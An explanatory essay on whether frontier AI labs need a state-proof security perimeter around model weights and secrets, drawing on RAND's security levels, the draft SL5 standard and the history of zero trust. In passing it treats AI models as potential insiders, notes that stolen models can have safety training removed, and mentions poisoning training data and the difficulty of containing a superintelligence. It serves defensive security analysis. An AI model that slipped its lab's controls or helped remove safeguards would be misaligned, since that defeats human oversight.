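# Does frontier AI development need a hardened security perimeter, and do perimeters leak?

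## What a security perimeter is and what frontier labs have to protect

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some security researchers and former officials argue that these companies must keep their most dangerous assets inside a boundary that even a state intelligence service could not easily breach. Others say every such boundary leaks, so safety has to depend on layers of protection inside it and on preparing for the loss of those assets.

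Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study written for the American research organisation RAND. It defines five classes of attacker and five matching levels of security.

### The assets

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate its output. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using a huge body of text and other data. The trained weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

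A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Nevo and colleagues placed the frontier models of 2024 in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. That size helps the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice and block than the theft of a password. But a connection that carries ten gigabits a second could still copy two terabytes in under half an hour, leaving the original in place.

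Weights are attractive to thieves because they cost far more to make than to use. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief also needs computing power and a description of the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training begins. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on the highest security level, pointed out that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety training that the lab added before release.

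None of this applies to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They can be tiny; Thiergart described secrets of "just a couple lines of code". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a thief can use stolen weights at once, while a stolen insight helps the thief build later models, given the chips and engineers to act on it.

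The case for putting training data inside the security perimeter is weaker. Labs scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they seldom have exclusive control of it.

Labs also have to protect access to their running models. A customer sends a question through the lab's public interface and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the lab's servers. The lab can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. Access can still reach the wrong people. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. Someone can also try to copy a model's abilities without a break-in by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

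### One lab and its boundaries

A hypothetical lab runs its newest model in a data centre, a guarded building full of specialised chips. Its researchers work in an office in another city, where they write code and launch experiments over the office network. The lab also rents machines and storage through cloud accounts, where it keeps backups and logs. Contractors grade the model's answers, service the cooling system and test the software. Every day, millions of strangers send text to the model through a public interface and get text back.

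A security perimeter is a controlled boundary, digital and physical, around valuable systems, with checks on what enters and leaves. A lab's security team could draw it tightly, around the machines that hold the weights, or widely, around the offices and cloud accounts as well. A tight boundary is easier to defend but only works if the weights are inside it. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND lists five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, the lab's own internal use, the public interface, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation hosts the model.

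The public interface complicates a lab's security perimeter. An air gap, meaning no network connection between a protected system and the outside, would block both remote intruders and paying customers. A lab that wants to sell its model online therefore needs some opening in the perimeter, and its engineers must work out how narrow that opening can be.

Suppose an intruder tricks a contractor into giving up a password and wants to use it for exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. On an old-fashioned corporate network the password might be enough, because such networks tend to trust any machine already inside them. A zero trust system instead checks every request, even those from machines inside the network, such as a computer in the head office.

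Defence in depth means several separate layers of protection, so that one failure does not lose the asset. In this lab, the stolen password might open a cloud account, but two people would still have to approve any access to the weights. An intruder who got past that rule might find only a software interface that lets users query the model without handing over the file. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, would slow the copying even if the interface failed. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a verified part of the processor, so control of the surrounding machine would not automatically expose the weights. These layers help only to the extent that a single failure, such as one stolen password, does not defeat several of them at once.

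Two further measures separate people and systems within the lab. Compartmentalisation gives each person or system only the information needed for their work. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the lab trains or tests a model, to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems.

Insiders can already get past many of these checks. An insider is any person or software agent who misuses authorised access, knowingly or not, such as an engineer who copies files before joining a rival or an employee who is careless with a login. Thiergart argues that labs should treat their own AI models as a new type of insider, since the models increasingly work within the labs' systems.

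### How RAND built its framework

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. They also reviewed academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press accounts.

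They used this material to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

Four of the categories are familiar forms of computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The first of these includes exploiting zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. A fifth category covers wiretaps, ways into air-gapped networks, and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals that equipment gives off as it works. Physical access ranges from planting a portable device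 to a military takeover. Supply-chain attacks go through a supplier's software, hardware or staff. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the lab. The last category is specific to AI and includes distillation and prompts that cause a system to execute code.

The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, first individually and later in workshops where they could debate. They used a scale from 1 (at most a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, though several obstacles may remain.

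On that scale, amateurs never score above 3, while the strongest state operations score 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors. Bribery scores 1 for a lone professional hacker and 4 for a crime syndicate. Placing a candidate scores 1 for everyone below the level of a state, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each of five independent attempts has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 per cent.

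### The five attackers and the five levels

The attacker classes run from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for "operational capacity". Each includes the abilities of the classes below it. Security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to them one for one. The examples in the last column illustrate Nevo and colleagues' definitions in plain terms.

| Level | Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Whom the level is meant to stop |
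|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying known tricks on many companies |
| SL2 | OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | A ransomware gang, or a disgruntled researcher |
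| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine assignment |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | A leading state that has made this theft one of its few highest priorities |

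The jump from SL3 to SL4 is larger than you would expect from the attackers' budgets. A state can intercept communications and give its operatives legal cover. It has usually paid for its tools already, so using them on one more target costs little. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

SL3 groups two threats that have little in common, a gang in another country and an unhappy employee. Nevo and colleagues put them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only in part. As a result, SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

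To turn these definitions into lists of measures, the team generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. For example, side-channel attacks score 1 for the first three attacker classes, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. The lists therefore include protection against the simplest attacks on electronic emissions at SL4 and more advanced countermeasures, such as injected noise and time delays, at SL5. The team also adjusted the lists through consultation to account for interactions between measures and the need for backup layers.

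Many of the measures on the resulting lists are boundary controls. SL2 restricts the weights to servers in guarded data centres. SL3 adds a restricted software interface to the weights, and SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on the output rate and a ban on personal devices near the machines. At SL5 the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, with a large exception for the copies that serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, that serving customers at that level needed further research and development, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

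The same lists also include many inner layers. Zero trust appears from SL1 onwards, in stages that follow a maturity scale from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and reach its top stage at SL4. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, automated detection of unusual behaviour, and honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them. RAND also specifies two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Anyone who calls for SL5 is therefore calling for both a hard boundary and eight layers, so defence in depth alone cannot divide the two camps. RAND acknowledged the importance of preparing for loss but left it out of the framework, along with sabotage and the misuse of legitimate access.

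The levels have become a common yardstick. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below SL3. Such a rating is less exact than it sounds. Nevo and colleagues did not test the levels experimentally, described their benchmarks as preliminary, and said the levels were not meant as a standard. The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. A lab could also complete every item on a list and still lose its weights through one overlooked copy, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

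The benchmarks are also less settled at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. For SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about what security against a state requires. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

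## The case that frontier AI needs a hardened perimeter

People who want labs to reach the top of RAND's scale start from different worries, but most of them rely on some version of six claims:

1. Whoever steals a model's weights gets the result of a huge investment for the small cost of running it, with no safeguards or monitoring in the way.
2. Nobody can undo the theft.
3. Capable states have the motive and the means.
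4. Staged release, monitoring for misuse and verified international agreements work only while the weights sit in a few known places.
5. If a rival can immediately steal an AI that speeds up AI research, the developer loses the lead that would have let it go carefully.
6. Strong security takes years to build, so a lab cannot add it when the need appears.

They conclude that labs should start work now on a boundary that could hold against a state.

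Most of the first three claims, and an early form of the last, come from the 2024 RAND study. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known version of the fifth in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *America's Endangered AI* (*Foreign Affairs*, March 2026), Fred Heiding and former US national cyber director Chris Inglis argue mainly from the history of Chinese theft. The sixth claim is the reason for *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026).

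These people are more connected than the list suggests. RAND consulted Inglis, and both the RAND study and the SL5 standard acknowledge security chiefs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be.

### 1. A stolen model is cheap to run

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in a podcast interview that a thief who runs a stolen model on other machines escapes the lab's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024).

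RAND's 2024 cost figures are out of date, but they show how much more it costs to train a frontier model than to use one. At those prices, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy almost 16 trillion tokens of output. A terrorist group that wanted ten million tokens of help with a weapon would pay about $50.

A state that wanted to run hundreds of thousands of copies as automated researchers would pay far more, because it would need an enormous number of chips. Aschenbrenner himself expects the fleets that run models to outgrow the clusters that train them. So the claim is strongest for misuse by small groups and weakest for the scenario that worries him most, in which a rival state uses the stolen model for AI research.

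Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would lose its value once the lab released a better one. Nevo thought that depended on the thief's purpose. In competition between countries, the model does lose value over time, although the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after the lab releases a better one.

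That reply assumes the thief could not get similar help elsewhere. RAND acknowledges this by listing the availability of comparable capabilities among the things to consider before choosing a security level. If a similar model is free to download, a thief gains little by stealing one. The value of a secure perimeter also depends heavily on how soon rivals could develop similar models without theft.

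### 2. Nobody can take it back

A company cannot recall stolen model weights or make them useless, as it can a stolen password by changing it. Even if the police catch the thief, they cannot be sure that no other copy exists.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak led to a catastrophe, and Meta itself later published the weights of newer models. The cases confirm that a leak is permanent, but when the model is fairly harmless, the problem is mostly commercial.

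Irreversibility matters more when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is. A lab that guards a harmless model too tightly loses time and money but can relax its security later, while a lab that guards a dangerous model too loosely can't correct the mistake. For this reason, RAND suggests that labs might apply strong security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed.

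Who steals a model also affects how far it spreads. A government would have its own reasons to keep a powerful model from everyone else, whereas a criminal gang might sell it and a disgruntled employee might post it online. A lab that can stop gangs and employees but not a top intelligence service has still reduced the number of people likely to get its model. This counts against treating all security below SL5 as failure.

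### 3. States want the weights and have ways to get them

RAND's evidence of states' means for cyber operations comes from budgets and staffing. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million on them. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. His figure deserves some caution because he was speaking to a congressional appropriations subcommittee, where agencies make the case for their budgets, but the general picture does not depend on it.

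States can also obtain tools that private hackers cannot. Nevo described a Chinese regulation that requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report the software flaws they find to the government. He said the government then passes these flaws to its own offensive hackers. This gives China a steady supply of zero-days found by others.

Heiding and Inglis cite past espionage and theft as evidence of motive. Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, catalogued more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. In one example, the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel took control software from American Superconductor in 2011 and later sold turbines containing it in the United States.

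Heiding and Inglis add that the United States failed to protect its assets in every one of the 300 incidents. That result is almost guaranteed, because a catalogue of thefts leaves out the attempts that failed. The list shows a long history of stealing valuable technology, but it can't be used to estimate how often attempted thefts from well-defended companies succeed.

Heiding and Inglis's evidence about AI systems is more recent and less conclusive. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw that would have let attackers run malicious software on an Nvidia server and perhaps steal weights from it. University of Toronto researchers showed that an attack on Nvidia's chips could distort the calculations used in training. Heiding and Inglis report no evidence that anyone exploited either weakness before researchers found it.

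Most of these writers have China in mind, though Russia also has highly capable intelligence services (War on the Rocks, 2025). In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese leadership had not yet understood what advanced AI would mean, and so had not ordered its most extreme efforts to steal it. He therefore believed labs did not have to reach the highest level of security at once, provided they stayed ahead of the growing effort to steal from them.

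Thiergart thinks that if China catches up and no longer needs to steal, the danger shifts to sabotage. Two countries that are level and close to automating AI research would each gain a lot by setting the other back a few weeks. An intruder might damage the training data or the model itself, perhaps so subtly that the lab only notices poor results. Unlike RAND's framework, the SL5 standard also covers the integrity of a lab's models and the lab's ability to keep using them. This is a larger job, because the perimeter must then stop harmful data from entering as well as weights from leaving.

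The more capable the attackers look, the less likely it seems that any perimeter will stop them. Aschenbrenner's list of state successes includes an intrusion into an air-gapped nuclear programme and the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He relays one unnamed expert's estimate that if China made stealing the weights its first priority, it would probably succeed even after a full private crash programme to secure them. The expert thinks only something close to a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. Aschenbrenner accepts that the government's security record is imperfect, but thinks nobody is better placed to protect the weights.

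### 4. Other controls assume the lab knows where the copies are

In a staged release, a lab first gives a new model to a small group, watches what happens and then widens access. Staged release and misuse monitoring both rely on the lab's ability to cut users off. The lab can't cut off someone who has stolen the weights, because they can run the model without an account.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) extend the point to treaties. If two governments agree that certain models may run only under agreed safety rules, each needs to know about every running copy of the other's models. Scher and Thiergart think one promising way to do this is to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and monitor that data centre closely. They list securing weights against theft among the measures that governments would have to start on early.

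But some agreements do not depend on secure weights. Scher and Thiergart also examine how one country could locate another's AI chips and check that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. Inspectors could do much of this by counting and monitoring chips, even if someone had already stolen a model. A treaty on who may train large models could therefore survive a theft that would ruin a treaty on how anyone may use them.

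Secure weights could support a treaty, but they might also make one seem unnecessary to the United States. Scher and Thiergart note that if strict chip export controls and very strong security preserved America's lead, Washington could regulate frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a time.

A hardened perimeter also conflicts in practice with treaties, which need inspectors who may come from the country the perimeter is meant to keep out. Under the SL5 standard, anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort in the rooms that hold protected systems. Inspectors could therefore be admitted in principle, although a security team would be reluctant to let them in.

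Keeping the weights secure does not guarantee control over who uses a model. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. The group did not need a copy of the weights to defeat the purpose of that release. But Anthropic could still cut off the access, which a lab cannot do once its weights have leaked.

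### 5. A lead gives a developer time to be careful

Aschenbrenner imagines an American lab that has trained a model able to do its researchers' work. Chinese intelligence copies the weights. Chinese labs, which may have been far behind, use the copies to do AI research and begin the same rapid improvement as the Americans. He calls this rapid improvement an intelligence explosion and expects it to end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Both sides then rush, because each fears that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and safety work is among the first things they cut.

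He cares about whether a developer's lead is one or two years or only one or two months. With the longer lead, the developer could spend an extra six months making sure that its systems behave as intended, which the shorter lead would not allow. Thiergart also values the perimeter for the time it gives. She does not believe that any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could delay trouble while people look for a better solution.

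Aschenbrenner's scenario could fail at several points. The thief needs enough chips to run the stolen AI researchers in large numbers, although Aschenbrenner thinks China may eventually outbuild the United States. The United States must also have a long lead to lose. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, but *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cited expert estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind. If those estimates are right, perfect security would preserve a lead of less than a year.

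Security can protect the leading lab's opportunity to use its lead for caution, but the lab still has to choose to do so. American labs compete with one another as well as with China, so a lab whose weights are perfectly secure may still rush if a domestic rival is two months behind.

Aschenbrenner thinks protecting algorithmic secrets is even more urgent than protecting model weights. He estimates that better methods make computing power about three times as effective each year, which compounds to roughly tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. He also estimates that American export controls raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs about threefold, so a single year's leaked insights could cancel the advantage those controls provide.

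RAND studied the same problem in 2024 and chose to focus on weights, partly because an engineer could memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, and many more employees need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. Aschenbrenner replies that only dozens of people at a lab need the important details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms that have kept secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

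He also predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but it is hard to tell whether he was right, because a quiet, successful theft looks much like no theft from outside.

Some critics object that strict security would slow American labs down. Aschenbrenner replies that a 10 per cent slowdown would still leave the country with 90 per cent of its progress as an advantage, whereas it would have no advantage if everything leaked. This confuses speed with lead. If American labs advance by 100 units a year and Chinese labs by 80, the American lead grows by 20 units a year. Slowing the American labs by 10 per cent would halve that growth to 10 units. His conclusion still holds if the alternative is immediate and total theft, which would leave no lead at all, but the choice is much closer if the leaks are partial.

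*Against Aschenbrenner* raises a different objection, that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps to bring that contest about. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who thought governments failed to remove the great dangers of the twentieth century because they framed them as threats to the nation rather than to humanity. This is a serious objection to a national race, but a weaker one to guarding weights, because the risk of terrorist misuse or the needs of a treaty could each justify that alone.

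### 6. Strong security has a long lead time

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach and suggested that the missing measures might take, for example, five years to develop and put in place. Five years from the study's publication is 2029.

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, has tried to turn this warning into a plan. The group began in March 2025 and includes engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. Its standard is still a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and published online that May.

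Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's strongest attacker category, OC5, which covers top-priority state operations. They write mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating its AI research. OpenAI had announced that it expected automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive had suggested that AI might be able to build its next generation by itself in only one or two years.

An air gap would shut out paying customers, but Thiergart and colleagues expect that, near full automation, more and more of a model's value will come from the research it does inside the company. A lab in that position could put its best model behind an air gap and still profit from it. It is unclear whether any company would give up the customers.

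The draft covers only measures that a lab must plan years ahead, mostly for buildings, chips and staff. Protected systems need windowless rooms that are shielded against radio leaks and follow the US intelligence community's construction rules. A company cannot easily add such rooms to a finished data centre. Chips take even longer because their makers settle the security features early in the design, so a lab that asks for a feature afterwards has to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on a separate processor for some protections, and that commercial designs were not built to resist an attacker with physical access. They also propose five tiers of staff vetting and monitoring, which a company would need time to set up.

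They want labs to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. They do not ask every lab to operate at that level today. This makes the argument easier to accept, because a lab only has to believe that dangerous models are likely enough to justify paying early for the slowest parts of the work, not that they are certain.

But if China is seven to ten months behind, a lab that starts the six-month switch only once its model can automate research could be exposed for most of its lead. To avoid that, it would have to decide well before its model reached that threshold, based on a forecast, and at a time when switching would slow its most valuable work.

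AI may shorten some of the delay. Models can already write code and find flaws, so the software work could go much faster than RAND assumed in 2024. That strengthens the case for starting with construction, chips and staffing, which AI is less likely to speed up.

The larger uncertainty is whether the plan can succeed. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can resist attacks by a state. They call detecting malicious content in incoming data an unsolved research problem, and say the best current defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Having an option by 2028 or 2029 therefore depends on early spending and on research that may fail.

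Progress so far gives some support to the warning about delay. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology judged that automated AI research would likely arrive before SL5 on the default path. The institute houses the task force, so it has an interest in presenting the work as urgent. But NIST, the US standards agency, was still taking comments on the first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in September 2026. And the outside reviews that Faisal described in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at least two levels short, with at most three years to go.

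### Any frontier model, or only some?

"Frontier AI needs a hardened perimeter" can mean that every model at the leading edge needs one, or that models above some level of capability do. Most people who make this argument mean the second, though they set different thresholds.

| Holder | What to protect | Which models | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Weights | Those that labs or policymakers judge worth securing | Mainly the labs |
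| Thiergart and colleagues | Weights, research, software, inputs and outputs | Those past a threshold that each lab sets | Labs, perhaps with government vetting |
| Aschenbrenner | Algorithmic secrets now, weights as AI nears human level | Future systems; he thinks the theft of GPT-4 would matter little | Labs at first, then largely the government |
| Heiding and Inglis | Weights, training systems and access by insiders | All those of frontier labs, for minimum controls | Congress and federal agencies, with the labs |

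Heiding and Inglis come closest to proposing a rule for every frontier model. They want binding minimum controls on all frontier labs, much as governments regulate nuclear security. They do not say that every model needs protection against a state's most determined effort, and their evidence would not show that it does. The history of theft, the low cost of running a copy and the permanence of a leak apply to any valuable model. Together they justify protecting it from criminals and dishonest employees, as a company would protect any secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They give only weak support for windowless rooms and an air gap around a model with a free equivalent.

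The case for SL5 depends on a model that could do exceptional harm in the wrong hands or greatly speed up AI research. Only such a model would endanger the public if its developer lost control of any copy, or let a rival who stole it erase the developer's lead. Because construction takes years, labs have to begin before such a model exists, so even this narrower case calls for work today, though most of it is preparation.

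A threshold creates two difficulties. First, somebody has to recognise in time that a model has crossed it, and RAND described the assessment of large-scale risks from models as a nascent field. Thiergart and colleagues leave the decision to each lab, but a low threshold would slow the lab's research, so it would be tempted to set a high one. Second, researchers work out the methods behind a dangerous model before they train it. If Aschenbrenner is right about the value of those methods, a perimeter imposed only when the model crosses the threshold will protect the weights but miss much of what a rival would need to build its own model.

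## The case that perimeters leak

Computer security specialists were arguing about perimeters long before there were AI model weights to steal. Sceptics point out that a boundary around anything useful has to let people, data and software through. Defenders must guard every way in against attackers who need only one and can keep looking for it. If a network relies on its boundary, an attacker who gets past it meets little further resistance. The sceptics conclude that an organisation should assume intruders will get in, focus on limiting what they can do there, and prepare to lose some of what it guards.

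### From firewalls to zero trust

When companies connected their networks to the internet, they installed firewalls to control which traffic could pass between the two. *Report of IAB Workshop on Security in the Internet Architecture* (Braden, Clark and colleagues, 1994) records an early dispute among internet engineers about firewalls. Critics said they gave a false sense of security and encouraged carelessness inside the network, where employees committed much of the computer crime against companies. Defenders replied that a firewall was an extra safeguard, not a substitute for good security behind it.

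Braden and colleagues also argued that a firewall mostly helps an organisation's weakest computers. In an organisation with thousands of computers, attackers look for the weakest one and spread from there. A firewall helps that computer a lot by extending the organisation's best defences to it. The best-defended computer gains almost nothing and becomes less convenient to use. By the same reasoning, a perimeter around a lab's offices would mostly protect poorly secured laptops and forgotten copies of the weights. It would add little to servers that already guard the weights well.

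In 2003 security chiefs from Royal Mail, BP, Standard Chartered and other large companies founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell, to campaign against reliance on the network boundary. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) reconstructs the forum's history from its archives and interviews with four founders. One of them, Paul Simmonds, recalled that AstraZeneca's perimeter in the 1990s contained 137,000 active network addresses and had about 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. Business partners and outside contractors also needed access through it. Simmonds compared the border to a sieve that kept out the lumps, such as amateurs running other people's attack tools, but let through many of the threats that worried him.

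The Forum's proposal was milder than its name suggests. Bleech (2005), in *Visioning White Paper*, described "de-perimeterisation" as essentially redesigning the perimeters between an organisation and the outside world. The founders wanted better firewalls, but on individual devices instead of at the edge of the network.

Another idea comes from cash transport. Some cash boxes stain the banknotes with ink when forced open, so the money is worthless to a thief and the van needs less armour. Encryption protects stored model weights in a similar way. This protection is harder to provide while the model is running, a problem confidential computing tries to solve.

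*15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), a retrospective by the security professionals' association ISC2, traces the term "zero trust" to a report by John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) complained that nearly every security device came with one port marked "trusted" and another marked "untrusted". He wanted companies to treat all traffic as untrusted, secure every resource regardless of its location, and give people only the access their work required. He also wanted them to inspect and log traffic inside the network, because most companies trusted a lot of it and checked very little.

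In December 2009, Google detected an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, admitted that the company had strong perimeter defenses but gave wide access to anyone who got past them.

Google responded with a redesign called BeyondCorp. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes an engineer who opens an internal code-review tool on a company laptop, perhaps in a coffee shop. The request goes to a gateway on the open internet. The gateway checks a certificate that identifies the laptop, then sends the engineer to log in with a second proof of identity. It confirms that the engineer is in the right group and that both the engineer and the laptop have a high enough trust rating for the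 tool. It repeats these checks on every request. An engineer in a Google office goes through the same process.

BeyondCorp removed the privileged office network but kept other boundaries. Every request had to pass through the gateway, only devices that Google managed could use company applications, and strict rules limited traffic between the new office network and the rest of Google's systems. Ward and Beyer also conceded that a perimeter works well enough when all employees work only in the company's own buildings. Most companies no longer work that way, but the windowless rooms in the draft SL5 standard would partly restore that arrangement.

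Zero trust entered official American guidance through NIST's Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). The publication calls perimeter-based security insufficient because attackers who breach the perimeter can then move around unhindered. It compares the problem to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mingle in a boarding area where everyone is treated as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoints closer to whatever they protect and makes the trusted area behind each one as small as possible.

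If an organisation keeps doing this, it ends up with a small perimeter around each valuable resource. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of zero trust still refer to perimeters in some way, and they expected most organisations to mix the two approaches. For a lab, then, the practical disagreement is largely about where to draw the boundary and how much to trust whatever is inside it.

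The NIST guidance also doesn't fully fit a frontier lab. Rose and colleagues wrote for civilian, unclassified systems, which need less secrecy than SL5 requires. Their principles do not cover anonymous members of the public, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on them. A lab can ask more of registered customers, but zero trust does not include a method for making a model safe for strangers to use.

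### Three boundaries that failed

The US Department of Defense keeps its classified networks separate from its unclassified ones. In 2008 malicious code crossed that gap on a flash drive. In his 2010 article *Defending a New Domain*, Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, blamed a foreign intelligence agency. He considered the incident the most significant breach ever of US military computers, according to *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010).

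Some of the troops who had contained the code doubted that spies were behind it. According to Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack*, the code was a variant of a fairly harmless three-year-old worm. If the doubters were right, the incident is weaker evidence of what a state can do. It also reflects worse on the air gap, which would have failed without anyone targeting it.

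The second case involves a trusted employee. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus, so he had access to client passwords. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. Kindervag recounts that Cummings and his partners stole about 30,000 identities, and that the thefts continued for two years after he left the job. The credit bureaus never noticed the thefts, but Ford Motor Credit, a customer of one of them, eventually did. The case shows how one person's access can expose three organisations at once, though it is a poor guide to what strict vetting could achieve, because a credit bureau is not a military network.

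In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, which many American companies and government agencies used. Customers installed the update themselves because they trusted the supplier. Walker cites SolarWinds as an example of attackers using one weak link to reach other organisations.

These cases make it hard to believe that any boundary is leakproof, but they are less informative about the theft of a very large file. The flash drive and the update both carried something in, and stealing 30,000 credit reports does not require moving terabytes. Someone stealing model weights has to get through the boundary and then move a very large file back out.

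### Why a lab is hard to enclose

Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, give reasons to think AI labs leak more easily than most organisations. Ladish was on Anthropic's security team when they wrote it, and Heim worked on AI governance. They point out that the paper introducing OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 had 31 authors. Each developer had a laptop and needed some access to the models. The code usually ran on cloud machines with many components, and the core of the Linux operating system alone contains more than 20 million lines of code. An attacker might find a flaw in any of these systems or trick one of the people using them.

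Ladish and Heim say most attempts to secure systems this complex have failed, and they count the Manhattan Project among the failures. They still think labs should make an extraordinary effort.

A practitioner who commented on their essay said a truly secure lab would design, make and run its own hardware, and write its own software with mathematical proofs of correctness. No individual would have full control of any machine, and a change would need the agreement of more people than the largest number of moles the lab expected to have. Any real lab makes many exceptions to these rules, such as using a shared data centre or a chip made elsewhere, and the commenter thought every exception would give attackers a starting point from which to spread.

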